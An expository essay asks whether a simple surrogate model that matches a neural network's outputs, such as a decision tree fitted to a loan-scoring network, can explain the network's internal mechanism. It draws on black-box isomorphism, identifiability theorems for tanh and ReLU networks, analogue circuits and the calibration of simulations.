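# Can a simpler surrogate that matches a neural network's outputs explain its internals?

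## Surrogate models of neural networks and the argument for learning from them

A surrogate model is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, which in machine learning is often a neural network. Because a trained network is very hard to read directly, researchers build a surrogate that is short enough to read, such as a list of rules or a small decision tree, and adjust it until it gives nearly the same outputs as the network. It is unclear whether a reader of the surrogate learns only which outputs the network gives or also the steps the network takes to reach them.

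Philosophers of science use the word "target" for the system one wants to learn about. Here the target is a trained network. Its mechanism is the series of intermediate steps, each causing the next, that turns an input into an output.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of small computing units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

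Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, print a complete network with only three units. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR): there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The units are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

The middle two, h₁ and h₂, are called hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. The network has only four possible inputs, so its whole behaviour fits in a table.

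| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A reader can see how this network works. Unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ is 1 only when both are on. The output unit subtracts twice h₂ from h₁, so the 2 in the last row becomes 0.

Jurafsky and Martin stipulated these weights, but in practice a network's weights come from training. A training program starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples, and compares its outputs with the desired ones. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and the program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the outputs are mostly right, though no one has decided what any hidden unit should stand for.

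### Why known weights do not make a readable network

Anyone with a copy of a network can print all its weights and record every activation for any input, but the result is a very long list of numbers. The XOR network has nine weights and biases, while the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, cites the GPT-3 figure to show why existing rules on explaining models may not fit such models.

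Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size, but also because training doesn't give names to the intermediate quantities the way a programmer does when writing a loan calculator by hand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also attributes the difficulty to the wiring, since each neuron (or unit) in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to serve many distinct functions. A single weight means little by itself. Jurafsky and Martin note that even for one unit that computes "and", infinitely many settings of the weights and bias give the same function.

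Researchers can sometimes find a readable mechanism inside the network itself. At OpenAI, they trained small language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, then traced how one of them closes a string of Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another separates single from double, and a later component copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. This small circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. However, these models are much smaller than the leading ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the conference paper on this work, says that scaling past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable remains a challenge.

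### A surrogate for a loan-scoring network

For most networks, nobody has such a trace, and a surrogate is one way to work without it. Suppose a bank has trained a network on its past loans. The inputs are facts about an applicant, such as income, debts, missed payments and years in the current job. The output is a score, and the bank approves applications that score above a cut-off. A rejected applicant asks why, and the bank's staff cannot find the reason in the weights.

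The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* gives a three-step recipe for this situation. Train the complex model; run it on a new dataset and keep its predictions; then train a readable model on that dataset, with the predictions in the place where the true outcomes would normally go. The bank's analysts might take 10,000 applications, record for each whether the network's score clears the cut-off, and fit a decision tree to the record. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a verdict. Theirs might come out like this:

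- If debt payments take more than 40% of the applicant's income, reject.
- Otherwise, if the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, reject.
- Otherwise, approve.

If the tree's output matches the network's on 9,400 of the 10,000 applications, their agreement rate is 94%. This rate is one measure of the surrogate's fidelity.

Besides trees, the 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* includes rule lists and sparse linear models (weighted sums of a few inputs) as options. It names TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, among the early methods for extracting trees or rules from networks. The loan tree is a global surrogate because it covers all applicants, while a local surrogate covers only cases similar to a particular one. LIME, a popular method, builds a local surrogate by making slightly altered copies of one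 applicant's data, running the network on them, and fitting a simple model to the results.

Trees are attractive because every path through one reads as an if-then rule. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *ReasonX*, built a tool that lets a user reason with such rules, for instance by asking for the smallest change that would turn a rejection into an approval. For an applicant with no missed payments whose debts take 45% of income, the loan tree's answer is to bring the debts down to 40%. That change might not lift the network's score over the cut-off. State and colleagues say explicitly that they must assume high fidelity for reasoning about the tree to approximate reasoning about the network.

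The tree is trained on the network's outputs, not on records of who repaid, so it is direct evidence about the network and only indirect evidence about borrowers. A perfect copy would reproduce the network's mistakes, and a close but imperfect copy can lose the accuracy that made the network useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. In several cases, a high-fidelity surrogate predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

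### Which inputs matter, and how the network uses them

People use a tree like this to answer two different questions. The first is which inputs the network's output depends on, such as whether missed payments count against an applicant, or whether a longer spell in the same job would have helped. The second is about the network's mechanism, or how it computes its output. The tree tests the debt share first and checks missed payments only for applicants who pass that test, but the network may or may not follow the same order of steps or contain a hidden unit that switches at 40%.

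Both answers are available for the XOR network. The table's input and output columns are enough to show that the output depends on both inputs. The columns for h₁ and h₂ are needed to show that the network computes the output by counting the inputs that are on and subtracting 2 when both are on.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for regulators. They reserve "explainability" for questions like why a model recommended accepting a credit application, and "interpretability" for how it arrived at the output. They also note that the US standards body NIST uses the two words the other way round, so an author's choice of word doesn't reliably show which question they mean.

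Anyone who can run the loan network can test whether missed payments matter by changing that entry and watching the score. A surrogate that matched the network on every possible application would give the same result, but one that matches only roughly may not. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how large the difference can be, though it compared eleven large language models with one another and did not test simpler models fitted as surrogates. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured how strongly each model favoured one answer and how far that preference moved when they deleted the prompt's sentences one at a time. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by squared correlation on a scale from 0 to 1, had a median of 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Part of this gap comes from pooling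 questions with different correct answers, because two models that both get a question right agree on it for that reason alone. Among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the effects of the deletions agreed better than the answers did. Chlenski and colleagues add that even perfect agreement on the deletions would describe causal effects of the input, not a complete internal mechanism.

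### Analogue models

The hope that a surrogate might also reveal the mechanism has a precedent in science and engineering, where people have long studied one system by experimenting on another that behaves like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, which share an equation. For small swings and no friction, the pendulum's angle θ obeys θ″ = −(g/ℓ)θ, where the two primes stand for acceleration, g is the strength of gravity and ℓ is the pendulum's length. The charge q in a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor obeys q″ = −(1/LC)q, where L and C measure the size of the coil and of the capacitor. An engineer can calibrate the circuit, or adjust it until its behaviour matches the pendulum's, by choosing L and C so that 1/LC equals g/ℓ. She can then find the pendulum's period by timing the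 circuit. The circuit is an analogue model, a system that people study in place of another because a stated correspondence links the two.

This does not mean that the pendulum contains a capacitor. The philosopher Mary Hesse called the properties that two systems share the positive analogy, those they do not share the negative analogy, and those not yet known to be either the neutral analogy. A network's intermediate steps belong to the neutral analogy for someone who has seen only its outputs. The same encyclopedia entry uses "surrogate model" more broadly than computer scientists do, for stand-ins such as the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans, and notes that their underlying mechanisms often differ from those of the target.

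### The argument from matching outputs to matching internals

Combining analogue modelling with the recipe for surrogates gives an argument in four steps:

1. The surrogate and the network give the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. What people learn from a system that behaves like the target carries over to the target, once they have calibrated the correspondence between the two.
3. Fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs is a calibration.
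4. So what people read off the surrogate's internals holds of the network's internals.

If the argument is sound, the bank can tell its applicant that the network checked the debt share and then the missed payments. Otherwise, it can say only that the network's decisions usually match what those two checks would give.

Few researchers would accept all four lines of the argument, but anyone who treats agreement in output as evidence about a model's reasoning relies on something close to it. Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) write in *Latent Debate* that a conventional surrogate, which imitates only inputs and outputs, does not truly reflect the model's internal structure. Their own surrogate, for language models that judge statements true or false, therefore starts from the model's hidden activations and treats them as arguments for and against the statement. But they still use agreement in output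 to test whether it is faithful to the model's "thinking". The surrogate's verdict matched the model's in 96.6% of cases on average for one Llama model and 83.6% for another. Plain averaging of the internal signals reached 90.0% and 80.0%, so the scores are little evidence that the model combines them through a debate in particular. Chen and colleagues call the method diagnostic and do not offer it as a definitive explanation of how the model reasons.

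Each line of the argument has a weak point. The outputs may not be the same, since most surrogates only have to agree with the network on a finite set of cases. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of linear and ordinary tree surrogates dropped drastically as the networks became more complex. A calibrated analogue may be informative only about the behaviour that the calibration covered. Fitting a tree may not be calibration in the engineer's sense, because she knew the equation of both systems before she chose a coil, and the bank's analysts have no such equation for the network. The conclusion may be false even where the outputs agree, because different intermediate steps can lead to the same result. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) lists a related finding, the Rashomon effect, in which fundamentally distinct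 models can be equally accurate on the same data but give conflicting explanations of the system behind it.

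## Black-box isomorphism and what equal behaviour determines

Real surrogates seldom match a network's outputs for every possible input, but suppose one does. How much we can then learn about the network's internals from the surrogate depends on what else we know about the two systems. Engineers and mathematicians worked out much of this decades ago for circuits and simple machines, and later for some kinds of neural network.

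### Corresponding inputs and corresponding outputs

A black box is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs. In the classic account, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that such a study can yield only a certain amount of information. The experimenter faces a sealed box with levers for inputs and dials for outputs, and keeps a dated record of both, which Ashby called the protocol. Anything the experimenter can learn about the box comes from rearranging that record. The philosopher Mario Bunge (1963) later put the approach into general mathematical form in *A General Black Box Theory*. He called his theory superficial because it ignored both the structure of the box and the nature of its stimuli and responses. For the same reason, it applied equally well to physical, biological and social systems.

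Two boxes can behave alike even if one runs on forces and the other on voltages, so a definition of equal behaviour has to include a translation. Let A(u) be the output of system A for the input u, and B(p) the output of system B for the input p. The two systems are black-box isomorphic if there is a one-to-one mapping α from all of A's inputs onto all of B's, and a one-to-one mapping β from all of A's outputs onto all of B's, such that

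B(α(u)) = β(A(u)) for every input u.

Translating the input and then running B gives the same result as running A and then translating its output. For systems with memory, u and A(u) are whole histories, such as ten minutes of pushing and the resulting motion, and both systems start from rest.

A claim of black-box isomorphism needs to specify both mappings. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The two gates are black-box isomorphic if α swaps 0 and 1 on both inputs and β swaps them on the output, but replacing one gate with the other in a machine without applying these mappings would break the machine. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, argues more generally that a claim of isomorphism is underspecified without stating which structure the mapping must preserve.

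For most surrogates the translation is trivial. The loan tree from the earlier example and the bank's network take the same application as input, and "approve" means the same thing for both. But the network outputs a score, and many scores correspond to each of the tree's verdicts, so β is not one-to-one. Ashby called this many-to-one relation a homomorphism and thought it was the usual relation between a model and a biological system. The tree is therefore at best black-box isomorphic to the network combined with the bank's cut-off, and its output doesn't show the difference between two approved applicants' scores.

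An isomorphism of internal structure also requires a one-to-one mapping from the parts of A to the parts of B, such that one part acts on another in A exactly when their counterparts do in B. Equal behaviour doesn't guarantee that such a mapping exists. Ashby illustrates this with relays, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. In his example, a line must conduct when, and only when, relays X and Y are both energised. Two contacts in series, one for each relay, produce this behaviour, and so does a line with a second X contact added. Ashby cites Claude Shannon's proof that indefinitely many other networks can produce any given behaviour of this kind.

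### One resonator and two circuits

A mechanical example shows how different two wirings can be when the behaviour is identical. A 1 kg mass hangs between a spring of stiffness k = 100 N/m and a damper of c = 2 N·s/m, and the far ends of both are fixed. The damper resists motion with a force proportional to speed. The input is an extra force F on the mass, measured from its resting position, and the output is the mass's velocity v. The force has to accelerate the mass, overcome the damper and stretch the spring:

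F = m·dv/dt + c·v + k·∫v dt

Engineers usually test such a system with a force that oscillates steadily at some angular frequency ω, in radians per second. They write the oscillation as a complex number and use j for the square root of −1. Taking a derivative then amounts to multiplying by jω, and integrating amounts to dividing by jω. The equation becomes F = (jωm + c + k/jω)·v. Since 1/j = −j, the velocity per unit of force is

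v/F = 1/(2 + j(ω − 100/ω)).

In the electrical case, a voltage source drives a current I through a coil of L = 1 H, a resistor of R = 2 ohms and a capacitor of C = 0.01 F, all connected in a single loop. The source's voltage V equals the sum of the voltages across the three components, so V = L·dI/dt + R·I + (1/C)·∫I dt. Because 1/C is 100, this equation has the same coefficients as the mechanical one, and I/V = 1/(2 + j(ω − 100/ω)). Engineers call this translation, which replaces force with voltage and velocity with current, the impedance analogy.

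A second translation, the mobility analogy, uses current for force and voltage for velocity. It gives a different circuit, with a 1 F capacitor, a 0.5 ohm resistor and a 0.01 H coil connected in parallel across a current source. The source's current splits between the three branches, so I = C·dV/dt + V/R + (1/L)·∫V dt. Since 1/R is 2 and 1/L is 100, V/I is again 1/(2 + j(ω − 100/ω)).

| | Mass and spring | Series circuit | Parallel circuit |
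|---|---|---|---|
| Input | force | voltage | current |
| Output | velocity | current | voltage |
| Source of the term ω | mass, 1 kg | coil, 1 H | capacitor, 1 F |
| Source of the term 2 | damper, 2 N·s/m | resistor, 2 ohms | resistor, 0.5 ohm |
| Source of the term 100/ω | spring, 100 N/m | capacitor, 0.01 F | coil, 0.01 H |

All three systems resonate at the frequency where the j term vanishes. That happens when ω = 100/ω, or at 10 radians per second, which is about 1.6 cycles per second. The response there is 1/2, so a force that peaks at 1 newton produces a velocity that peaks at 0.5 metres per second, and 1 volt in the series circuit produces 0.5 amperes. At half or twice that frequency the response falls to 1/√(2² + 15²), or about 0.07, in each system. The match isn't limited to steady oscillations. The three differential equations are the same apart from the names of the variables,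 so any history of pushes, translated into volts or amperes, gives the corresponding history of outputs. (An engineer could also build a circuit that runs a thousand times faster, and rescale time in the translation.)

Only the parallel circuit, which the mobility analogy produces, keeps the topology, or pattern of connections, of the mechanical system. The mass, spring and damper all meet at the same moving point, so they share one velocity and divide the applied force. The components of the parallel circuit likewise share one voltage and divide the current, whereas those of the series circuit share one current and divide the voltage. Disconnecting the damper leaves the mass oscillating on its spring, and disconnecting the resistor in the parallel circuit leaves the coil and capacitor exchanging energy. Disconnecting the resistor in the series circuit breaks the loop and stops the current.

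A person with only the response curve could not tell which of the two circuit diagrams was correct. Ashby made the same point with a similar pair of machines, a heavy wheel turning in a trough of liquid and a circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. He wrote that when their central parts are covered, the machines are indistinguishable through an infinite number of tests.

### What equal behaviour does fix

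The response curve still carries some information about the system's internals, because no system with a single energy store, such as a spring and damper without a mass, could produce this resonance. Two theorems make this kind of inference exact, one for finite-state machines and one for linear systems like the resonator.

A box has a button and a lamp, and each press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. The simplest mechanism that does this has two internal states. Another has four: it counts presses from 0 to 3, starts again at 0, and lights the lamp at 1 and 3. If both start with the lamp off, no sequence of presses will tell them apart. In 1956 Edward Moore studied sequential machines like these, in which inputs can take the machine from any state to any other. He proved that among all the machines that no single experiment can distinguish from a given one, exactly one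 has the fewest states, ignoring how the states are named. For the lamp, it is the two-state machine. Pressing the button and watching the lamp is enough to identify that machine, but not to determine whether the box contains it or the four-state counter.

Rudolf Kalman found a counterpart for linear systems. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, quoted Moore's theorem beside his own and remarked that the two evidently concern the same abstract facts. His systems have the form

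dx/dt = Fx + Gu, y = Hx

where u is the input, y is the output and F, G and H are matrices. The list x holds the state variables, which carry everything about the past that matters for the future. The resonator needs two, for instance the velocity of the mass and the force in the spring. Suppose that two systems with constant matrices respond identically from rest, and that neither has more state variables than the behaviour requires. Kalman showed that the state of one is then always Tx, where x is the state of the other and T is a fixed invertible matrix. The second system's matrices are TFT⁻¹, TG and HT⁻¹. Two such minimal systems therefore differ only by a change of coordinates.

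This fixes a good deal. The number of state variables is the same for both systems, and so are the frequencies at which they ring and the rates at which the ringing dies away. But a change of coordinates can mix the variables, and then the diagram of what acts on what changes too. Ashby gives an example with two variables, where a prime marks the value at the next step:

x′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + y

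y′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + x

Each variable depends on the other. Now let u = x − y and v = x + y. Subtracting and adding the two equations gives u′ = −u and v′ = v + v², so u and v do not interact. Ashby's system is nonlinear, but the change of coordinates is linear. The same behaviour therefore has two exact descriptions with different wiring diagrams.

Kalman's other result concerns systems that are not minimal. A state variable may be uncontrollable, meaning the input cannot affect it, or unobservable, meaning it cannot affect the output. Kalman proved that the response from rest depends only on the part of the system that is both controllable and observable, and identifies only that part. One of his examples is a network with a coil and a capacitor. It behaves like two parallel branches, one with the coil and a 1-ohm resistor and the other with the capacitor and a 1-ohm resistor, where the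 coil's value in henries equals the capacitor's in farads. When a voltage is applied to the network at rest, flux builds up in the coil and charge on the capacitor, but their effects on the total current cancel exactly. The network therefore draws the same current as a single 1-ohm resistor, which would be a perfect surrogate for this response but would not reveal that the original contained a coil and a capacitor.

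### Uniqueness theorems for neural networks

Kalman noted in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear version of the problem. Neural networks are nonlinear, and for them the question of whether behaviour leaves only one possible answer about the internals is called identifiability. The best-understood networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Here is one with a single input x and two hidden units:

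f(x) = 3·tanh(2x + 1) + 5·tanh(x − 1)

Two obvious changes to its weights leave f the same. One is to swap the hidden units. The other is to flip the signs of a unit's input weight, bias and output weight, which turns 3·tanh(2x + 1) into −3·tanh(−2x − 1). At x = 0 the unit's activation is then −0.76 instead of 0.76, but it still contributes 2.28 to f. The two orders of the units and the two sign choices for each unit give eight settings of the weights in all.

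Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two minimal networks that compute the same function differ only by interchanges of hidden units and sign flips. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) restates his result, which covers tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output. Such a network is reducible if one of its hidden units is constant or has no effect on the output, or if two hidden units always have equal or opposite activations. A network that is not reducible is minimal, meaning that no network of this type with fewer hidden units computes the same function.

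The number of equivalent settings grows quickly, to about 3.7 billion for ten hidden units, but all of them contain the same ten intermediate quantities, up to order and sign. Matching outputs therefore establishes matching internals here: a researcher who found a second two-unit tanh network with exactly the same outputs as f could read its hidden activations and know those of f, up to order and sign.

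Reducible networks can differ in more ways while computing the same function. The unit 3·tanh(2x + 1) can be split into two units with the same input weight and bias, whose output weights are 1 and 2, 10 and −7, or any other pair that adds up to 3. A network can also gain two units that compute tanh(7x), with output weights of 1 and −1. Both units respond to the input, but their contributions cancel and never affect f, much like those of the coil and capacitor in Kalman's network.

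Charles Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks with many layers. It proved that, under generic conditions, the exact function such a network computes determines its number of layers, the number of units in each, and all its weights and thresholds (biases), up to the same symmetries. A shorter account by Fefferman and Scott Markel, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, lists the conditions. All weights and thresholds must be nonzero, thresholds in the same layer must differ in absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leading from one unit into the next layer must not be a fraction with a small denominator. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability 1.

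The proof treats the inputs as complex numbers. Vlačić and Bölcskei explain in *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) that tanh becomes infinite at some complex inputs, and that the pattern of such points in the network's output encodes the layers and the weights. They add that Fefferman derived his conditions from this technique, so they may not be the weakest possible. For instance, his conditions exclude the two-unit example because its weights on x are in the ratio 2 to 1, but Sussmann's theorem covers it. In *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020), Vlačić and Bölcskei fully resolved when tanh networks are identifiable up to such changes of sign and order, including networks whose connections skip layers.

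ReLU networks, which are more common today, have an additional symmetry. ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so one can double the weights and bias entering a unit and halve the weights leaving it. In the XOR network from the previous section, this would turn h₁ from a count of the inputs that are on into twice that count. Such rescaling is harmless for most purposes, but minimal ReLU networks can also differ in ways that no interchange or rescaling explains. Consider

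ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1 and ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1).

Both networks output x + 1 for every x. Neither could do this with fewer units, because a single ReLU unit is flat on one side and cannot produce a line that slopes everywhere. Yet the units of one switch on or off at x = 0 and those of the other at x = −1. Later theorems prove that deep ReLU networks are unique up to interchanging and rescaling units, but only under further conditions that exclude cases like this one.

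### What the theorems require of a surrogate

All these uniqueness results assume exact agreement over a whole continuum of inputs. The XOR network shows why a finite list isn't enough. Its four inputs and outputs also fit a network with the units

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂).

This network takes the difference between the inputs and drops the sign, without counting anything. It agrees with the counting network on all four rows of the table, but the two can differ on other inputs. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, for example, the counting network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0. If two tanh networks agree throughout any small range of inputs, they agree everywhere, because their functions are so smooth, but agreement on 10,000 separate loan applications doesn't guarantee this.

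Near agreement is not enough to determine a network's internals either. Adding a unit 0.001·tanh(7x) to f changes the output by less than 0.001 for every x, but gives the network three hidden units instead of two. The loan tree's agreement is both inexact, at 94%, and measured only on a sample.

The theorems also assume that both systems belong to the same known family. Fefferman's theorem requires both to be layered tanh networks, although the number of layers need not be known in advance. A decision tree has no hidden units to match with the network's, so no uniqueness theorem would apply even if the two agreed perfectly. Suppose that a simple loan network computes the score tanh(w(0.4 − d)), where d is the share of an applicant's income spent on debt payments, and that the bank approves scores of zero or more. For every positive value of w, the one-line tree "if d is over 40%, reject"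 matches the bank's decision for every possible applicant. The same tree also matches a network with two hidden units whose score is tanh(0.4 − d) + tanh(3(0.4 − d)). The tree correctly gives the rule that the decisions follow, but it contains no information about how many units produce the score or what each one computes.

A surrogate from the same family avoids this problem, but the remaining assumption, that neither system has redundant parts, may still fail. Exact redundancy is improbable in a tanh network with arbitrary weights, though two of its units may be nearly identical. It arises easily in a ReLU network, since a unit that stays at zero for every possible application contributes nothing. Suppose an analyst fits a tanh network with five hidden units to one with fifty, each in a single layer. If the fifty-unit network is minimal, Sussmann's theorem implies that the surrogate must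 differ from it on some input, so the uniqueness result no longer applies. If the surrogate matches it exactly, at least forty-five of the fifty units were redundant. The surrogate would reveal the part of the network that determines the output, but not what the redundant units compute.

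## Calibration and what it licenses

The argument for reading a network's internals off a surrogate depends on treating the fitting of the surrogate as a calibration. People use that word for several activities. An engineer who builds a circuit to imitate a machine calibrates it by choosing its scales, such as how many volts stand for a newton. A scientist calibrates a computer simulation by adjusting its unknown parameters until the output fits some measurements. The engineer's activity is scaling, and the scientist's is fitting. (In machine learning, "calibrated" can also mean that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the loans rated at a 10% risk of default do default, but that has no bearing on whether one system can stand in for another.)

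### Scaling a circuit

The series circuit that imitates the mass on its spring, with its 1 H coil, 2-ohm resistor and 0.01 F capacitor, runs at the same speed as the mass. An engineer who wants to try many different pushes may prefer a faster one. Suppose she wants everything to happen in a thousandth of the time. The current then changes a thousand times faster, so a coil a thousand times smaller produces the same voltage. The capacitor collects charge for only a thousandth of the time, so it must also be a thousand times smaller. The resistor stays the same, because its voltage depends only on the current at that moment. The new circuit has a coil of 1 mH, a capacitor of 10 µF and a resistor of 2 ohms. Its response at angular frequency ω′ is

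I/V = 1/(2 + j(0.001ω′ − 100,000/ω′)).

Substituting ω′ = 1000ω gives 1/(2 + j(ω − 100/ω)), which is the response of the original circuit and of the mass. The new circuit resonates at 10,000 radians per second instead of 10, and 1 volt still produces 0.5 amperes at resonance. After a sharp push, the mass's ringing takes 1 second to shrink to 37% of its initial size. The new circuit's ringing takes 1 millisecond, so the circuit can reproduce an hour of the mass's shaking in 3.6 seconds.

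The engineer needed no record of the mass's motion to do this. She chose a time factor of 1,000 and let 1 volt stand for 1 newton and 1 ampere for 1 metre per second. The values of the three components then followed from the mass, the damper and the spring. Since each component has a counterpart, she can use the circuit to predict the effect of a different spring. A spring four times as stiff corresponds to a capacitor of 2.5 µF. With that capacitor the circuit resonates at 20,000 radians per second, so the mass would resonate at 20 radians per second. A direct calculation for the mass gives the same result. The philosopher Sterrett, in *Experimentation on Analogue Models*, notes that engineers once used such circuits routinely to explore changes in a mechanical design.

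### Scaling a lake

Scaling can also work when no one can solve the target's equations. Sterrett describes a laboratory model of Lake Superior that S. L. Lien and J. A. Hoopes used to study wind-driven currents, in work published in 1978. They shrank horizontal distances by a factor of 300,000 but depths by only 1,000. The lake is about 400 metres deep at its deepest point, so the model held about 40 centimetres of water there. If they had also shrunk depths by 300,000, it would have held little more than a millimetre.

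Sterrett explains that two systems behave alike in some respect when the dimensionless numbers that govern that behaviour are equal in both. A dimensionless number is a ratio in which the units cancel. Lien and Hoopes matched two of them:

- The Froude number compares inertia with gravity. It is U/√(gH), where U is the speed of the water, g the strength of gravity and H the depth.
- The Rossby number compares inertia with the Coriolis force, the sideways deflection that the Earth's rotation causes. It is U/(fL), where L is a horizontal distance and f is proportional to the rate of rotation.

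These two requirements settle the remaining scales. Gravity is the same in the laboratory as on the lake, so to keep the Froude number equal, speeds must shrink by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. Time is distance divided by speed, so times shrink by a factor of 300,000/31.6, or roughly 9,500. The reported ratio is 1/9480, so one day on the lake corresponds to 9.1 seconds in the basin. To keep the Rossby number equal, the basin must also rotate, about once every 12 seconds for the lake's latitude. The researchers warped the floor of the basin so that the depths would be right while it turned, blew air across the water from different directions, and photographed aluminium particles drifting on the surface.

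A drift of 1 centimetre per second in the basin stands for about 32 centimetres per second on the lake. Other properties don't convert so simply. The basin's bed is 300 times steeper than the lake's, and viscosity matters far more in the basin because the same water moves more slowly over much shorter distances. The researchers could expect such differences because they knew which ratios they had matched. Hydraulic engineers still use the method. In *Circulation in Lake Ontario*, Hui, Farnham and colleagues (2021) matched the same two numbers in a model of that lake. The model's currents agreed with the few field observations available and showed the circulation more fully than those observations could.

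### Fitting a simulation's parameters

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) defines calibration as fitting a computer simulation to observed data by adjusting its parameters. Statisticians who work on calibration divide these parameters into two types. A physical parameter, such as the strength of gravity, has a true value whether or not anyone fits a model. A tuning parameter has no true value, and its best setting is whichever one makes the model fit.

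Philosophers disagree about how much a fitted simulation represents. In *Simulation and Calibration*, Haar (2021) argues that calibration changes what we can learn from a simulation. Modellers often begin without knowing the values of parameters the simulation needs, and calibration reduces that uncertainty. On this view, the outcomes of a calibrated simulation are "physically meaningful and relevant", and any comparison of simulations with experiments must take the calibration into account.

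Boge, in *Tune In and Find Out* (2021), draws a more cautious conclusion from particle physics. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use simulations to work out what their detectors should record. These simulations contain free parameters, for example in the models of how quarks and gluons bind into larger particles. Boge asks whether such parameters are physical quantities, and whether experiments keep giving them the same values. The 27 free parameters of the standard model, the basic theory of particles, appear to pass both tests, but those of the simulations do not. Each experimental collaboration keeps many "tunes", or settings of the same model, for different purposes, and one group of physicists has proposed tuning a model on the same data being analysed. This would be odd if the model accurately represented the collisions. Boge therefore treats tuned models as cognitive instruments,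 which help physicists draw correct conclusions without having to represent what happens. Physicists can still trust a result if it stays the same across several tunes.

The two positions are compatible if Haar's claim is about a simulation's outputs and Boge's is about its parameters. A simple example with a known answer shows how much the two can differ.

### A machine with a little friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, study a machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, an effort x would produce work βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as the effort increases, so the work is really

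0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

Friction reduces the machine's work from 0.65 units to 0.62 at an effort of 1, and from 2.6 to 2.17 at an effort of 4. The simulation leaves out friction and uses y = βx, where β is a physical parameter, the slope of the true curve at zero effort.

In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) gives the values of β from fitting this simulation to noisy measurements of the machine. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which indicate the uncertainty in each estimate under this analysis.

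| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The estimate is about three standard deviations below the true value of 0.65 with 11 measurements from the middle range, and almost seven below with 91. More data reduce the calculated uncertainty around a wrong estimate. One estimate, 0.656, is close to the true value only because of chance noise, and the estimate moves away again as more data are added.

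The fitting procedure is working correctly here. As data accumulate, a model's estimates approach the true parameter if the model has the right form, and otherwise approach whichever value fits best. *Inference for misspecified models* sets out this general result. A straight line fits a drooping curve best when it is less steep than the curve's start, so the friction missing from the model lowers the fitted β. Using the true efficiency would make the simulation worse. At an effort of 4, a β of 0.65 overestimates the work by 0.43 units, while the fitted 0.565 overestimates it by only 0.09.

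The same thing happens with more familiar quantities. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) fits a model that ignores air resistance to a ball falling through air. The best-fitting gravitational acceleration is 7.41 m/s², but the true value in the example is 10 m/s². The paper also fits the equation of an undamped spring to a spring whose swings die away. Because the equation leaves out damping, the best-fitting stiffness is 1.76 instead of the true value of 2.

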